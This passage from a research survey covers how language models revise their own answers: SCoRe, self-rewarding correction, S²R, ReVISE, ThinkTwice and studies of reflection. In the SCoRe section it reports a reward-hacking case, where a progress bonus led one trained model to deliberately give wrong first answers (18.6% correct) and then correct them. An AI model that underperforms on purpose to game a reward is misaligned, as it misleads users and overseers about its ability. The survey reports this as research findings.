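The study compared revision and sampling at equal numbers of solutions, not equal numbers of tokens. The models reasoned less in later rounds, so revision received less computation than sampling, and the gap might be smaller at equal computation. Better feedback helped revision. When the prompt included errors from the hidden tests as well as the visible ones, revision caught up with sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a smaller one.

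### Using both

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, proposed dividing computation between revisions and new samples according to the difficulty of the question. The first answer to an easy question is often nearly correct, so a revision can repair it, while a hard question may need a different approach, which new samples are more likely to find. They sorted MATH problems into five levels by how difficult they were for a version of PaLM 2 and chose the best mix of revisions and samples for each level. This used up to four times less computation to match or beat the usual approach, in which a trained scoring model picks the best of many independent answers.

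The result doesn't transfer directly to prompted loops, because Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the model to revise after finding that prompting alone didn't work. They also used 2,048 samples per question to estimate difficulty and didn't count that compute in the comparison. A developer would need a way to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

ARR doesn't need to estimate difficulty, because it samples a new answer when the current one stops changing. Most of its improvement came from these new samples, which added 3.0 to 6.0 points, while revising the first four answers added at most 2.5. Sampling a new answer sooner, once the final answer stayed the same, added another 2.2 points on OlympiadBench and made little difference on MATH500.

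*CoRefine* (2026) uses confidence signals to decide how much refinement a question needs. It averaged between 1.4 and 4.8 iterations and was at least as accurate as a vote that always used the maximum number of samples. That comparison favors refinement, because a vote can also stop early once enough answers agree.

Other methods have the model use several attempts at once. In *Learning to Refine* (2025), the model reads four independent answers to a competition problem and writes a new one. This did better than a single answer for every model tested, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the gain tended to be larger for models with at least 14 billion. Because the model sees several solutions, it is less likely to stay with one faulty approach than in an ordinary revision loop, although all four answers may share an error.

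Parallel-Distill-Refine, from *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, repeats a similar process. In each round the model writes several drafts, condenses them into a summary of limited length, and uses the summary to write the next drafts. Madaan and colleagues report both a total token budget and a budget for the tokens on the path to the final answer, which determine how long the user waits. With eight drafts of 300 tokens, a summary of 200 and a final answer of 300, the model writes 2,900 tokens, but the user waits for only 800 if the drafts run at the same time.

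Voting doesn't work for every task. Software can count how often a model answers "28", but two correct proofs or programs rarely have the same text. One alternative is to have the model choose the best of its own samples. Mirzaei compared this with counting on the same eight answers. Choosing scored 5.3 to 17.3 points lower than counting for the two smaller models and 1.3 to 2.0 points lower for the 7B model, where the differences weren't statistically significant. Sampling is therefore a weaker alternative to revision on tasks where software can't count matching answers, unless a test or proof checker can pick out a good sample.

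## Do models trained to reason still need the loop?

Reasoning models often check and correct their work before they answer, which makes a prompted loop less necessary. Another round can add little on benchmarks they have nearly solved, though it sometimes helps on harder problems.

A reasoning model may already have tried two approaches, rejected one and recalculated the result before anyone asks it to review its answer. The prompted review is then a second round of revision, and the errors left to find are those the first round missed. Researchers have also trained models specifically to revise, but the first attempts mostly failed.

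### Why examples of correction weren't enough

An obvious way to teach a model to revise is to train it on cases in which a model corrected itself. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answered, then answered again after a prompt about a possible error. The prompt didn't reveal whether the first answer was right.

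One set of training examples contained only successful corrections. Another paired the model's wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The table shows results on 500 test problems. The fix and break rates are calculated from the published shares of changed answers.

| Training | First answer | After revision | Fix rate | Break rate |
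|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

A model given only successful corrections had no examples of when to leave an answer alone, and it kept changing right answers to wrong ones. Adding such examples protected the right answers but also made the model less likely to change wrong ones. In the fifth row, revision didn't correct any wrong answers or make any right answers wrong.

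Kumar and colleagues call this reluctance "behavior collapse". The model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it with few or no changes. They also identify distribution shift, in which the training examples contain the old model's mistakes but the trained model makes different ones. In a similar experiment on programs, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 47.3% of another model's faulty programs before training on paired answers and 59.8% afterward. But when the trained model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

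### SCoRe's two stages

Their alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on answers the model generates during training, so the model is trained on its current mistakes. This addresses distribution shift but not collapse, since a model can still get a high reward by answering well the first time and changing nothing.

In the first stage, training therefore rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The only way to earn more is to revise better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second answer becomes

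$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number, ideally above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, correcting a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right one earns 1, and spoiling a right one costs 2.

SCoRe gained 4.4 points from revision, or 22 problems out of 500. The paper's headline figure of 15.6 points is the difference between this gain and the untrained model's 11.2-point loss from revision, so most of it comes from avoiding that loss. A stronger baseline, reinforcement learning on the first answer alone, reached 61.8% without revision. SCoRe's final score was 2.6 points higher but took two answers per problem.

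With a budget of 32 answers, a majority vote over 16 answers, each revised once, gained 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 for a vote over 32 independent answers. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision and caution that later rounds may be less effective.

The bonus could also teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. With $\alpha = 2$, a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3 over the two attempts, while two right answers score only 2. This apparently didn't happen with SCoRe, whose first answers were 60.0% correct both with and without the bonus. The problem did occur in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used a simpler bonus, giving 1.5 for a corrected answer and 1 for any other correct final answer. After 150 training steps, the model got 18.6% of its first answers right on MATH500 and 77.6%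 of its final ones.

### Training the check as well as the answer

SCoRe always revises, whereas in self-rewarding correction, the main method of Xiong and colleagues, the model first evaluates its answer and revises only if it judges the answer wrong. To produce training examples, the model writes 50 answers to each problem and several evaluations of each answer, and software keeps an evaluation that agrees with the answer key. The model also attempts corrections, including some of right answers that it has been told are wrong, so that it learns to finish with the right answer even after a mistaken evaluation. After training on these examples, it goes through reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer.

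These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with reinforcement learning that trained the same model to answer once:

| Benchmark | One answer, trained to answer once | First answer, self-rewarding | Final answer, self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 79.4% | 75.8% | 80.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.5% | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Minerva Math | 33.1% | 34.0% | 38.4% |

Minerva Math consists of more advanced quantitative problems. The advantage over a single answer is only 0.8 points on MATH500, or four problems, but 3.9 and 5.3 points on the two harder benchmarks. The model makes fewer revision calls than a loop that always revises. In a separate experiment, Llama 3 8B averaged 1.25 answers per attempt on GSM8K and 1.65 on MATH.

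*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model three actions: solve, verify and end. The model verifies every solution, then solves the problem again if the verdict is "incorrect" or ends if it is "correct". In the first stage of training, the model imitates examples with up to four attempts, with more attempts for harder problems. Ma and colleagues then compare two kinds of reward. The outcome-level reward depends only on whether the last solution is right. The process-level reward also scores every earlier solution, and scores each verification by whether its verdict matches the answer key.

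The first stage of S²R, which used about 3,100 examples, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH500. Outcome-level rewards then raised it to 84.4%, and process-level rewards to 83.4%. The gain from 51.0% is weak evidence about verification, because the starting model was poor at producing a complete answer in the expected form. Xiong and colleagues measured 65.4% for the same model, and its developer's instruction-trained version scores 83.2%. Training on an equal number of long solutions from another reasoning model reached 80.2%, about 1.4 points less than training on the examples with explicit verification. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verification examples gave the lower score, 49.6% against 51.4%, though outcome-level rewards later raised the S²R model to 55.0%.

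### How well do models learn when to stop?

In both methods, the model's verdict on an answer also determines when to stop. The next table shows how often versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B judged answers correctly. They judged different answers, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

| Model | Benchmark | Right answers approved | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, examples only | MATH500 | 93.0% | 47.7% |
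| Self-rewarding, with reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 98.6% | 47.6% |
| Self-rewarding, with reinforcement learning | OlympiadBench | 97.8% | 39.3% |
| Self-rewarding, with reinforcement learning | Minerva Math | 94.2% | 32.4% |
| S²R, verifies by solving again | MATH500 | 91.2% | 56.7% |
| S²R, verifies without solving again | MATH500 | 82.8% | 68.0% |

On MATH500, reinforcement learning made the self-rewarding model less likely to reject right answers but no better at catching wrong ones. It still approved more than half of its errors. About 76% of its first answers were right, compared with roughly 85% of those it approved, so an approval was only modestly informative. A rejection was much more informative, because about nine in ten rejected answers were wrong. The model then corrected about 42% of the wrong answers it had rejected.

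This bias towards approval may be sensible. A model that is right three times out of four and struggles to repair its errors loses little by approving too many answers. The mix of training examples also affects how often a model approves its answers. In training a version of Llama 3, Xiong and colleagues raised the number of examples with right first answers from 60,000 to 125,000 and kept the number with wrong first answers at 125,000. The share of right answers the model approved rose from 63.6% to 72.1%, but the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 82.4% to 75.3%.

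Ma and colleagues chose to use the stricter verification, shown in the last row, for their training examples. They suspect that a model that solves the problem again is too easily influenced by its previous solution.

In *ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025), the model judges its answer only by choosing between two markers, one that ends the answer and one that starts a refinement. It first learns to prefer the right marker from training pairs that show each answer with the right marker and with the wrong one. It then learns to correct mistakes from examples in which a reference solution follows a wrong answer. Teaching both skills together gave worse results.

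The model chooses to stop by producing a single marker, so software can read the probability it assigns to stopping. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K, this probability was higher for the right answer in about 76% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, compared with 50% for guessing. When Lee and colleagues used it to weight the votes among eight answers, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 33.9%. So the signal is real but weak, at least in a model this small. A developer could still set how high the probability must be before the model stops, which is harder with a confidence score that is nearly always above 90.

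ReVISE also did better when it refined an answer than when it discarded the answer and tried again. But the fresh attempts used a temperature of 0.7, while the refinements always took the most likely next token. This difference in sampling may have made the fresh attempts less accurate.

Later work suggests that models have to be trained to judge their own answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to answer didn't improve how well it verified its own answers, but training it to verify did improve its answers. *LaSeR* (2025) reads the model's verdict from the probabilities at the last token of the solution, so the model doesn't have to write a separate evaluation.

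### ThinkTwice

Jiao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkTwice*, train revision without a bonus, a written critique or any label that tells the model whether its first answer was right. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct ones.
2. Software picks one of those solutions at random and asks the model to review and improve it. The model writes several revisions, and the same reward applies to them.

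The review prompt is the same for right and wrong solutions, so the model has to learn both to correct the wrong ones and to keep the right ones. The first solution is already part of the prompt in the second step, so making it worse has no benefit in that step.

Jiao and colleagues found that the balance between the two skills changed during training. At first, the revisions mostly corrected errors. Later, there were fewer errors to correct, and the break rate on the training problems fell almost to zero. The best version trained by the standard method, which rewards only first solutions, spoiled right answers more than five times as often. Revisions of correct solutions also became shorter, so the model wasn't just using the second step to write more.

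These are the results for Qwen3-4B before and after one prompted revision. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four answers is right.

| Training | AIME | MATH500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 29.2 → 45.3 | 88.5 → 92.8 | 39.6 → 40.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 39.1 → 48.9 | 91.9 → 93.8 | 41.0 → 42.9 |
| ThinkTwice | 44.1 → 60.4 | 93.6 → 95.7 | 42.9 → 43.9 |

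ThinkTwice had better first answers and gained more from revision on AIME. The pattern was similar for OLMo3-7B, where the average over five benchmarks rose from 64.2% to 69.4% with revision. ThinkTwice took only 3% longer to train than the standard method for the same number of steps.

The scoring overstates the benefit of revision, however. A round that made three of four right answers wrong wouldn't lower the score, and a user without an answer key can't tell which of the four is right. Each revised answer also takes two calls, so a fairer baseline would be eight unrevised answers. Some repairs completed solutions that the first attempt had left unfinished, and a longer first attempt might have done the same.

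### Does reflection change the answer?

Long reasoning often contains phrases such as "Wait, let me check". *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these checks are why reasoning models do well. The study collected 3,427 pieces of reasoning from each of eight open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. Another model marked every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The study counted the text between consecutive answers as a reflection.

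Over 90% of reflections kept the same answer or restated a correct answer in another correct form. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the reverse of what an efficient stopping rule would do.

The 2% is not the share of wrong first answers that were fixed, because most first answers were already right and a model usually reflected several times. If 70% of first answers are right, a gain of 3 points removes a tenth of the errors. That is a modest improvement, but many prompted loops lowered accuracy. The measurement also leaves out corrections made before the first complete answer. For example, if a model makes a multiplication error in its second step and fixes it immediately, the fix counts toward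 the accuracy of its first answer.

Kang and colleagues then asked why training on long reasoning helps if the reflections so rarely change anything. They cut off examples of correct reasoning after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two small models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Training on the version with the most reflection raised scores by 4.05 points compared with the version with the least. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. They suggest that the model learns several routes to a solution from the reflections and can then use them on its first try.

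The result also supports stopping earlier. Ending the reasoning after a few plausible answers used 24.5% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points. That loss is about as large as the gain from reflection in many of the models, so stopping early suits users who care more about speed than about a few points of accuracy.

### Errors inserted into the reasoning

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models correct errors partway through a solution. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a second model inserted an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division. The first model then continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it. The table gives the share of problems solved with and without the inserted error.

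| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, with error | MATH500, no error | MATH500, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

The last two models in the table are reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1.9 points on MATH500, while each of the other models lost more than 20. R1 is also by far the largest, with 671 billion parameters, so training may not explain all of its lead. But QwQ recovered more often than two models that are more than twice its size.

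QwQ's ability depended on the style of the text. When a different model had written the beginning of the solution, QwQ's score on GSM8K with an error fell from 66.4% to 24.0%, and it often didn't start its usual checking. R1 still scored 87.0%. In a loop where one model revises another's draft, a reasoning model may therefore not apply its trained habits to the unfamiliar text.

Silver and colleagues also note that ordinary models sometimes recovered, which fits Tsui's finding that many of them can correct an inserted error after the word "Wait". They conclude that training for reasoning strengthens an existing ability. They acknowledge that inserted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own, so R1's scores don't show that it would catch 90% of its own mistakes.

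The two studies are compatible. R1 can recover from an error while working towards an answer, as Silver and colleagues found, yet rarely change its answer once it has reached one, which is when a prompted loop starts.

### What another prompted round adds

Recent reasoning models mostly gain little from an extra round. Gemini Pro models improved little in *REFINEBENCH* and in most of Stav and colleagues' tests, and GPT-5 lost accuracy in Liu and Meng's tests. Jiao and colleagues also found that a frontier model scored slightly lower on AIME 2024 after it was prompted to refine its answers.

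Some of these gains are small because there was little left to gain. Qwen3-4B trained with standard reinforcement learning improved by only 1.9 points on MATH500 after a prompted revision, compared with 9.8 on AIME. But revision reduced its failures by 24% on MATH500 and only 16% on AIME. A small gain on a nearly solved benchmark doesn't mean that revision has stopped working. Room to improve doesn't guarantee a large gain, either. ThinkTwice failed on 57% of the Minerva problems, and revision removed less than 2% of those failures.

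Strong models have made larger gains on harder tasks, such as GPT-5.5's review of its own contest programs and the Olympiad pipelines. In both cases, the model could rewrite the program or start a new proof as well as review its finished answer. A reasoning model that is only asked to reconsider mostly repeats what it has already done, while a new procedure or a fresh start gives it something else to try.

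The extra computation could also explain part of these gains. Developers can set how long many reasoning models run before answering, so the natural comparison for a prompted round of critique and revision is a single answer with the same number of additional tokens.
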